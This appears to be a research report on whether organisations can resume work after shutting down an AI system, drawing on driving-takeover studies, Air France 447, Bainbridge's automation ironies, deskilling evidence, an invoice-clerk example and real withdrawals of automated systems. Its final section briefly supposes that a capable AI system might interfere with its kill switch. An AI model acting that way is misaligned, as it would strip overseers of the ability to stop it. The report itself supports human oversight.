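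People take over faster when the situation is urgent. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent scenarios and 3.95 in the least urgent. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were one second faster the next time, so even a little practice seems to help.

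Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a 2020 presentation by Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, also points out that the participants knew they were in an experiment. Averages hide the slowest drivers, who may be the ones who crash. The analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

Newer work confirms that no single figure can describe how long drivers need to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that most drivers respond fairly quickly while a minority take much longer. Takeover times in real cars can also be quite different from those in simulators. For example, the average was only 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. More warning improves the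 outcome up to a point, but drivers may ignore a very early warning because it can seem like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin, but they say this still needs testing.

Some cars give far less warning than even a fast driver needs. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study of real cars, two vehicles alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver relying on the alarm would probably have reacted too late.

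A quick takeover can also leave the car in more danger for a moment. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of real takeovers by 364 drivers, whose cars could steer and control their speed under supervision. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

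Drivers often step in because a situation is getting worse, and it may keep getting worse until the brakes take effect, so the takeovers didn't necessarily cause the danger. But the car evidently doesn't become safe as soon as a person regains control.

Understanding the situation may matter more than taking over quickly. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, a 2025 experiment, 15 people went through four emergency takeovers in a simulator. They didn't get significantly faster, but they scored better on questions about their surroundings and crashed less. Takeover time did not correlate with the number of collisions. With only 15 participants, this is weak evidence, though it fits the pattern on real roads.

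Drivers in these experiments have advantages over someone who takes over from an AI agent. They are already in the driver's seat, they know how to drive, and they can see most of what they need through the windscreen. They also usually get a warning while the automation is still working. An immediate shutdown gives no such warning unless something else keeps the task going, and whoever has to take over may not have pressed the button.

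### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 is a well-known case of automation handing back a task without warning. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, when ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The final report of the French accident investigation agency, BEA, gives the sequence of events, which looks like this when timed from the disconnection:

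| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnected, and one co-pilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left side was correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
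| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The usual remedy is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept raising it, and everyone on board died.

The co-pilot had the controls almost at once, which was an excellent takeover by the standard of the driving experiments. But the crew knew too little about what the aircraft was doing and had too little practice at flying it in that condition. The aircraft left its safe flying range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and neither co-pilot called for the procedure for unreliable speed readings. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as attributing the co-pilot's excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection".

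The two co-pilots had 6,547 and 2,936 hours of flying experience, and both had practised with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft needs more delicate handling.

Nobody chose to turn the autopilot off in this case, and the crew also lost their speed readings, so it isn't a test of a kill switch. Pilots routinely disconnect a working autopilot without trouble. However, people are most likely to shut down an AI system when something has gone wrong, so whoever takes over may also face a fault, unreliable information and surprise at once.

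### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a quarter of a century before the crash. The paper was mainly about factories and chemical plants where operators watched an automated process and took over if it failed. Designers automate such processes partly because they consider people unreliable. But they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including the hardest one, dealing with the automation's failures.

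The first difficulty is lack of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner tends to overshoot and then overcorrect. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge argues that operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because takeovers happen when something is wrong.

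Awareness also takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind the current readings and a set of predictions and decisions about what would happen next. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system starts with none of this and must act on minimal information until there is time to check and think. A driver may grip the wheel in three seconds, but someone taking over a chemical plant or a portfolio of half-negotiated contracts could need half an hour just to understand it.

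Telling the operator to pay attention doesn't help much. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so an alarm has to do the monitoring. An operator who must write down the readings may copy the numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and the plant relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. Operators at one plant switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present, apparently because they valued the practice or were bored.

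The last irony in the paper is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. An AI agent that fails every three years doesn't keep its supervisors in practice the way one that fails every week does. The paper argues briefly from earlier studies and industrial experience, and it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Its central problem has lasted, though. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) considers automation as daunting a challenge as it was in 1983, and adds that operators now often face several automated systems that don't communicate with one another.

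### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence from medicine is a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that, at the end of 2021, began using AI to spot polyps on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.

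If using AI caused that fall of six percentage points, then doctors became noticeably worse at working without it within three months. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite the study for deskilling, which they define as regression through disuse. But there are several reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill:

- The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result.
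- The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed.
- Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is less than they had found without it before. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.
- The doctors were very experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to do one.

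The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully once they were used to a system that pointed things out. If so, their attention might return a few days after a hospital switches its AI off, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. In either case, patients seen in those first days might be examined less well.

Studies of pilots suggest that some skills last much better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This partly contradicts Bainbridge,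 who expected physical skills to fade, but it also lends some support to the concern about knowledge. The pilots' trouble with thinking is probably the more relevant finding for AI agents, because most of the tasks that organisations now give them consist of thinking.

Some people never acquire the skill, which Tsim and colleagues call "never-skilling". *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. However, developers who used the assistant mainly to ask how things worked did about as well as those who had no help, which suggests that how people use AI affects whether they learn. The experiment measured learning over a single session, so it can't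 show what happens to someone who has known the job for ten years.

Young doctors may be at particular risk. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees said they used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. They give the example of a junior doctor whose AI-written notes are flawless but who struggles to explain the reasoning behind them. They propose a way to decide which tasks trainees should do themselves but don't test it.

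There is fairly strong evidence that skills fade without practice, but only limited evidence on how fast AI causes this. An organisation that needs to know whether its own staff could still do the work would learn more by asking them to do some of it than from this research.

### Twenty clerks, then four

Even skilled people can't take up the whole task again if there are too few of them. Suppose a company's invoice agent handles 1,200 invoices a day. Before the agent was introduced, 20 clerks handled 60 each, but only four of them still work there. The company then finds a serious fault and shuts the agent down indefinitely.

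The four clerks can handle 240 invoices a day, so the backlog grows by 960 a day and reaches 9,600 after ten working days. The company then brings in 22 more clerks, for a total of 26, who can handle 1,560 invoices a day. That is 360 more than arrive, so they clear the backlog in about 27 more working days. The shutdown itself may have taken a few minutes, but the company needs more than seven weeks to get back to normal.

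The result depends heavily on how many clerks the company can find:

| Clerks from day 11 | Invoices handled per day | Daily fall in the backlog | Further working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 0 | It never clears |
| 21 | 1,260 | 60 | 160 |
| 26 | 1,560 | 360 | About 27 |
| 32 | 1,920 | 720 | About 13 |

Restoring the original staff of 20 is not enough, because they can only keep up with new invoices. The clerks' speed matters just as much as their number. If the 22 new clerks each handle 45 invoices a day while they learn the job, the team of 26 processes 1,230 a day, and the backlog falls by only 30 a day. Clearing it would take 320 working days unless the new clerks became faster.

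A backlog doesn't necessarily make payments late. If the clerks always take the oldest invoice first and all 26 work at full speed, no invoice waits more than about eight working days, so a company with 30 days to pay would still pay everyone on time. But if finding the extra clerks took 60 working days instead of ten, some invoices would wait for 48 working days, or nearly ten weeks, and many suppliers would be paid late.

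The company can also handle only urgent invoices at first, such as the electricity bill and payments to suppliers who are short of cash. If one invoice in five is urgent, that makes 240 a day, which is exactly what the four clerks can manage. The other 960 still pile up, so the backlog grows as fast as before, but the damage comes later. If three in ten are urgent, the clerks fall behind by 120 a day on the urgent invoices alone.

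Somebody also has to work out which invoices are urgent. At one minute each, sorting 1,200 invoices takes 20 hours. Four clerks working an eight-hour day have 32 hours between them, so they would have 12 left, enough to handle 90 invoices. Sorting by due date in a spreadsheet would be much better, if the company has the dates in a form the spreadsheet can read. Even then, invoices that can wait today will become urgent later, so sorting mostly gives the company time to find more clerks.

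The clerks need working tools, too. When the agent took over, the company may have cancelled its licence for the old accounting software or withdrawn the clerks' permission to approve payments. The agent may have kept its notes on disputed invoices in a format that only it uses. Bainbridge saw a version of this problem in control rooms, where operators who were used to computer-generated displays could lose them in an emergency. One suggestion was to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and use the computer for the detail. Similarly, the company could save a plain list of unpaid invoices every night somewhere the agent's failure can't affect.

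### Keeping the ability to do the work

Organisations can keep a workable fallback in several ways, meaning the people, older system or simpler procedure that takes over the task when the AI is off. All of these ways require resources, and nobody seems to have tested most of them for AI agents.

The oldest idea for keeping people in practice is regular manual work. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. At the invoice company, each of the four clerks could handle 15 invoices a day without the agent. This would take about two hours, a quarter of their time, and the agent could do the same work more cheaply. It would maintain the four clerks' skills, but it wouldn't supply the other 22 people.

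The driving studies offer some support for practice, since people were faster at their second takeover and crashed less as they gained experience. But those gains came within one experiment and may not last for months. Flight 447 suggests that practice needs to resemble the conditions in which people will have to take over. Bainbridge points out that no one can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses.

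A drill with the AI off tests the whole arrangement, including passwords and staffing. If the company turned its agent off for one day each quarter, 960 invoices would wait until the next day, when the agent could presumably catch up. That short delay would be worth it to discover that two of the four clerks can no longer log in. In a hospital or a chemical plant, a drill could put people at risk, so it might have to take place on a simulator or in one part of the site at a time.

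Keeping more staff is the surest way to have enough of them, and the most expensive. A company that kept all 20 clerks would lose much of the saving that led it to use an agent. It could instead train 22 people from other departments for a day every three months, which would take 88 working days a year. They would be slower than full-time clerks, and their own departments would have to do without them in an emergency. The company would still be much better prepared than if it started recruiting on the day of the shutdown.

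Another approach is to make taking work back routine. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes rules for teams that share their work with AI. A team keeps a register of every task it has delegated, with the name of the person responsible for the result and a record of how well the AI has performed. The AI gains independence slowly, after several work cycles without serious errors, but any member of the team can reduce that independence at once without asking permission. Teams also schedule periods in which people do delegated work without the AI.

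Bara wants teams to be able to return a task to a person "without friction or stigma". This is sensible, because a manager who has publicly championed an agent may be reluctant to admit that it should stop doing a task. In an invented example, a team of six spends about 30 minutes classifying tasks at the start of each two-week cycle and 15 minutes reviewing the results. These figures exclude checking the AI's work and the human-only periods, which are likely to take much more time. Bara has not tested the framework in a real organisation, and concedes that teams under pressure may drop some of its safeguards just when they need them.

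Software can make it easier for people to take the task back. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets users turn the AI component on and off while the rest of the system keeps running. Clerks could carry on in the same program, with the same records, after switching the agent off. The design can also include a way to return the system to its state before an AI decision, and a guard that allows the AI to run only under set conditions.

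The company would have to build and maintain the manual mode, even though hardly anyone might use it. CSIRO warns that performance depends heavily on the quality of the parts that don't use AI, and that repeatedly switching between modes could cause problems in systems that have to respond immediately. One of its examples is a Baidu minibus that an employee can switch to manual driving by braking. Such vehicles show that the switch is practical, but not that the employee will drive well after months of watching. The minibus also needs an employee on board at all times, which removes much of the reason for automating it.

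A more demanding proposal would require each chemical plant to show that its staff can run it safely for 72 hours with the AI off. In most documented cases, AI in these plants only advises operators or adjusts settings, and independent safety systems can still shut the process down. But in a 35-day field test by the companies Yokogawa and JSR, AI controlled part of a plant by itself. Under the proposal, each plant would also decide in advance which events require turning the AI off, who makes that decision and how soon people must stabilize the process, perhaps within 30 minutes. The AI would return first as an adviser, while operators kept running the plant and compared its recommendations with their own decisions.

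The main advantage is that a plant either passes such a test or fails it, whereas almost any company can write in a manual that its staff will "switch to manual". The plant would have to pay for extra staff, training and probably lower output during the exercise. So far, the proposal rests on an imagined exercise, in which operators expected to stabilise a distillation column within half an hour and then found that they needed much longer. A real plant might do better or worse, and finding out is the purpose of the test. (Some laws also require organisations to keep a fallback.)

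### When there is nothing to return to

All these measures assume that people once did the task, or at least could do it. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, points out that Bainbridge had in mind industrial processes that people used to run by hand, whereas many of today's systems were automated from the start. A company founded this year might give its invoices to an agent on its first day. It would have no former clerks to call back, no old procedure to revive, and nobody to teach new employees.

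That company could still hire clerks, because other people know how to process invoices. The problem is harder when there is more work than people could practically do. Suppose the agent processes invoices so cheaply that the company starts buying in much smaller amounts and now receives 60,000 invoices a day. If each clerk can process 60 a day, the company would need 1,000 clerks. No sensible company would keep that many in reserve, and buying in such small amounts makes sense only if an agent pays the invoices.

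Sometimes people are too slow to take the task back. A system that screens card payments for fraud might have a fraction of a second to approve each one while the customer waits. Even a skilled analyst who needs two minutes per payment can't replace it, and adding colleagues wouldn't help, because every customer would still wait at least two minutes. Lundberg and Johansson describe control in terms of the points at which a person can perceive what is happening, decide what to do and act. In a process this fast, all three points may pass before a person has read a line of the payment details.

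People can still take back some control in such cases, though they will be doing a different job. They might accept much less work, go back to buying in bulk, or replace the AI system with a few simple rules, such as refusing all card payments above a certain amount. A bank that did this would stop some fraud but annoy many honest customers. The people in charge would set the level of service, while older software made the individual decisions. That may be acceptable, but it should be planned before the shutdown, because customers and suppliers will need to know what to expect.

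Bainbridge was stricter about processes that can fail dangerously within seconds. They need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, because no operator could work out what was happening in time. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build such a process if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

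## What happened when institutions switched automated systems off?

Governments and companies have withdrawn many automated systems that people relied on, sometimes within hours. In the best-documented cases, the work rarely returned to people who used to do it. Some of it went to different people, some went to another automated system, and some didn't get done.

The two British systems withdrawn in 2020 only graded or sorted, and ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it in 2023. People now depend on AI for much more of their work, so a similar withdrawal today could do more damage.

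### England's A-level grades, August 2020

English universities choose their students mainly by their A-level exam results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government cancelled the summer exams and planned to award calculated grades instead, as Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) recount in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to standardise the results and make them comparable with those of earlier years.

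Pupils received the calculated grades on 13 August. Many grades were lower than teachers had proposed, and after four days of protest the government abandoned the model. Pupils then received their teachers' grades but kept any calculated grade that was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

People could take over this quickly only because teachers had graded their students weeks earlier and Ofqual had those grades on file. The usual procedure, in which examiners set A-level grades by marking papers, still did not return, because there were no papers to mark in 2020.

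Ofqual knew in advance roughly what the teachers' grades would do to the results. In July, Ofqual (2020) estimated how A-level results in England would compare with 2019 if it used those grades alone:

| Grade | Change in the share of results, compared with 2019 |
|---|---|
| A* | Up 6 percentage points |
| A or above | Up 12 percentage points |
| B or above | Up 13 percentage points |

The final results must have been at least as high as the teachers' grades, because the model could only raise them. Two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result upgraded, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*.

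It is harder to say whether the grades became more accurate. In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Ofqual compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019, and checked whether both varied in the same way by pupil, school and subject. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, TeachingTimes reports, but most of these patterns had hardly changed. This suggests that teachers were about equally generous to different kinds of pupils and schools. The comparison can't show whether a particular pupil deserved a B, because nobody knows how that pupil would have done in the exam.

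Ofqual had also noticed in July that some schools graded much more generously than others, and that a few were a little severe. The model was supposed to correct for this. When the government dropped the model, nobody took over the correction, so a pupil with strict teachers was at a disadvantage unless the calculated grade was higher.

### Britain's visa-sorting tool, August 2020

The UK Home Office used an algorithm called the streaming tool to sort visa applications before officials decided them. Statewatch reports that, according to the campaign group Foxglove, the tool had processed every visa application to the UK for years.

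Foxglove represented the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) in a legal challenge to the tool. JCWI argued that the tool discriminated by taking nationality into account. It also argued that the tool reinforced its own results, because applicants with a "suspect" nationality were more likely to be turned down, and the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping that nationality on the suspect list. Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for JCWI, adds that the tool encouraged officials to look for reasons to confirm its rating.

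The case never reached a hearing. On 3 August, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension began on 7 August, and the Home Office promised the redesign by 30 October.

An interim system replaced the tool the same day. Civil Service World reports that the new system left two groups of applicants unsorted, including people eligible for an electronic visa waiver. It sorted everyone else by personal attributes, such as evidence of previous travel, and ignored nationality. The Home Office thus changed how it sorted applications but mostly kept sorting them.

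Officials had made the visa decisions all along, so they still had the skills and authority to make them. But there seems to be no published comparison of refusal rates, waiting times or errors before and after the change. Switching off the tool also did not help people whom officials had already refused. If JCWI was right about the tool's influence on officials, some may have kept the same suspicions after it was gone.

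### Italy's block on ChatGPT, spring 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after addressing the concerns. Because the block was sudden and affected a single country, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

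*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

That figure refers to the chance that a developer would publish a release, a finished version of a program for people to download, on a given day. The block reduced this chance by 1.2 percentage points, from only about 2.4%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and even their total activity on GitHub did not fall.

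The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. It found no significant change in output overall, though Italian users closed fewer "issues" (bug reports or requests for improvements). Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

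One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed programmers for longer and reached a different conclusion. It covered 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it, and counted new projects, changes to code and proposals to add code to a project. During the block, the Italian total was 6.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, and afterwards it returned to its earlier level. The average Italian user made about six contributions a week, so the loss was roughly one contribution per user every two or three weeks.

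Beginners seem to have suffered most. The quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently produced 15.2% less during the block and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced users showed no significant change. Programmers' output was about 8% lower in the first week of the block, close to normal in the third and 7% lower in the fourth, so they did not steadily get used to working without ChatGPT.

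The two research teams disagree about whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners. Bonabi and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only a few days, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because their own study found a fall in the first week. The teams also defined beginners differently and compared Italy with different countries. In both studies, the effect on programmers as a whole was small.

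Some Italians got around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both jumped in the days after it began. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, also remained available. Bonabi and colleagues doubt that many programmers switched to it, because output fell by similar amounts in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and in those it didn't. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, adds that many of the programmers may not have used ChatGPT before the block. The effect on those who relied on it could have been considerably larger than the average.

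Investors seem to have expected more harm than the programming data show. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that the shares of Italian firms with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9% during the block. But share prices reflect expectations, and some investors may have feared a long ban or stricter rules afterwards.

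The programmers in these studies used ChatGPT to answer questions and suggest code, but they still decided what to do with its answers. They therefore had little work to take back when they lost access. A team whose agents now write, test and install software would have much more.

### What people do when ChatGPT is down

One advantage of outages as evidence is that they have little to do with how well the system was doing a particular person's work, whereas a government usually withdraws a system because something is wrong with it.

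Stock markets record activity minute by minute, so researchers can measure how trading changes when ChatGPT fails. During outages, trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, according to an account of one such study by Singapore Management University. By comparison, earlier research found that trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers.

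*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) looked only at individual investors and found a smaller drop. They made about 65 trades in a given stock in an average five-minute period, and about four fewer during an outage, a fall of 6.3%. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and outages of less than half an hour.

Most trading therefore carried on, but some investors seem to have waited or given up. This may not have hurt them, because avoiding a bad trade leaves an investor better off. But it shows that people who are free to act without an AI system don't always do so, even when they have every tool they need.

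In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), software engineers said they worked more slowly and searched for answers by hand when language models were unavailable. Several had come to treat colleagues and documentation as a fallback for the AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers through four days without language models and found gaps in how they worked. Both studies rely on what people reported in interviews and diaries, and neither measured how much work they completed.

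Employees may also replace the missing system without asking anyone. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* discusses a 34-hour outage and warns that staff who already use AI against company policy will look for their own substitute, and that some might fall for a fake message offering access to ChatGPT. Switching off an approved system could therefore move the task to an unapproved one.

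### When a provider retires a model

AI companies regularly shut down old models on dates they announce in advance. These planned shutdowns are much more common than emergency ones, and they show how well software developers prepare when they know when a model will be shut down.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes in which developers moved their applications off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were retiring. The companies gave between two weeks and a year of notice. Kim found 22,555 such changes in 17,703 projects and could match 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Two people independently checked a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct the estimates.

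Developers made an estimated 82% of the changes after the shutdown date, when the application had already started to fail. Projects did no better if they were popular, if their developers had been through a retirement before, or even if they had a layer of software designed to make switching between providers easy.

The figure probably exaggerates the problem for businesses. Many GitHub projects are hobbies or experiments, and their owners may not have noticed or cared that the projects had stopped working. But the study also leaves out projects that were never repaired.

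The repair was to connect the application to another model. That is a sensible way to fix a chatbot or a translation feature, but it doesn't return the task to people. If most of these developers missed a deadline announced weeks or months ahead, deployers are unlikely to be ready for a kill switch used without warning.

### Anthropic's models in 2026

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest recent case to an emergency withdrawal of a leading AI model. Anthropic applied the US order on foreign nationals to everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A group of American organisations received permission on 26 June to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

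The models were off for nearly three weeks, but they had been available for only three days before that. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet hardly anyone can have reorganised their work around it in three days. Customers could go back to what they had used the week before, which for many was an older Claude model. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on their work. The same order a year after release would have been a far more serious test.

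Fable 5 was also slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried the government. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and the older Opus 4.8 model handles those instead. A customer who gave Fable 5 the same job in June and July might therefore have had part of the July job done by Opus 4.8.

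An organisation can also lose access to a system in some parts but not others. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The administration had tried to ban Anthropic from government work, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. On 28 August, a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

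The ruling didn't settle the government's position on Anthropic. A week later, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that the designation still applied, although the commerce secretary had suggested that Anthropic and the president were getting along (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). In late October, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, expanded its deal with Anthropic. The deal offers federal agencies 40% off Claude usage with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

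An employee in one office could therefore have lost an AI system that a colleague elsewhere got at a discount. Little public information exists about what the affected staff used instead or whether their work suffered.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the human procedure still in place? | Did the same people return to the task? | Who or what did the work next? | Was the result better or worse? |
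|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, 2020 | No, but teachers' grades were on file | No, teachers replaced examiners | Teachers, except where the model's grade was higher | More generous; accuracy unknown |
| Visa sorting, 2020 | Yes, for the decisions | Officials had never stopped deciding | A revised sorting system | Not measured |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Yes | Programmers had never stopped programming | The same programmers, some using workarounds | Little change or slightly worse; studies disagree about beginners |
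| ChatGPT outages and share trading | Yes | Investors had never stopped trading | Mostly the same investors | 6% to 10% less trading; unclear whether that is worse |
| Retired models, 2024–2026 | Often there had never been one | No | Another AI model | Most repairs came after the application had failed |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Probably, after only three days | Not recorded | Often an older AI model | Not measured |

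None of these cases clearly involved people resuming a task they had given up. The officials, programmers and investors had kept working throughout, with some help from software. The teachers took on a decision they had never made before, and newer models mostly replaced the retired ones. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the situation that should worry a deployer most, in which an agent has done a job for years and the people who used to do it have left.

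This gap probably exists because an organisation with nothing to fall back on has a strong reason to keep a faulty system running, or to repair it quietly, which leaves no withdrawal to study. The British government could drop its grading model in four days because it had another set of grades ready, and the Home Office could suspend its tool because officials could decide visas without it. The known cases are therefore likely to make taking a task back look easier than it usually is.

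The public record is also skewed towards disputed cases. The British cases became public because pupils and campaigners objected to the results, but a company that switches off a disappointing agent and gives the work back to its staff without dispute has no reason to announce it. Some successful returns to human work must have gone unrecorded, though nobody knows how many.

Outages avoid part of this problem because nobody chooses them, but they are short enough that people can wait them out. An investor can put off a trade until ChatGPT is working again, and a programmer can spend the afternoon on something else. If the four clerks at the invoice company, whose agent is off indefinitely, also waited, they would have another 960 unpaid invoices by the end of the day.

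## Will the switch be used when it is needed?

At a company with four clerks and 1,200 invoices a day, anyone considering shutting down the invoice agent knows that unpaid bills will start piling up the same morning. A working kill switch is little help if the company can't cope without the agent, or if the person in charge hesitates until the money is gone. A sufficiently capable AI system might also interfere with the switch.

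### When is it worth stopping?

A simple rule compares the risk of carrying on with the price of stopping. Stop the system if:

probability of serious failure × loss avoided > cost of interruption

The loss avoided is only the part of the damage that a shutdown would prevent. Dividing the cost of interruption by this loss gives the lowest probability of failure at which stopping is worthwhile.

Suppose an administrator suspects that the invoice agent has begun paying a fraudster. Shutting it down during an investigation would cost €50,000 in overtime and late fees, but would save €2,000,000 if the suspicion is correct. A shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 2.5% (50,000 ÷ 2,000,000), so the administrator should stop the agent even if it is very probably working properly.

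If most of the clerks have left, the same interruption might cost €400,000, because the company has to find and train replacements while suppliers wait. This raises the threshold to 20%.

| | Enough clerks remain | Most clerks have left |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Cost of interruption | €50,000 | €400,000 |
| Threshold | 2.5% | 20% |
| Best decision if the risk is 10% | Stop the agent | Let it run |

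Dependence on an agent can therefore weaken a kill switch even when the button still works and the administrator is just as brave and well informed as before. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss from leaving a suspicious agent running is €200,000. That is now less than the cost of stopping it, so the company is right to let it run.

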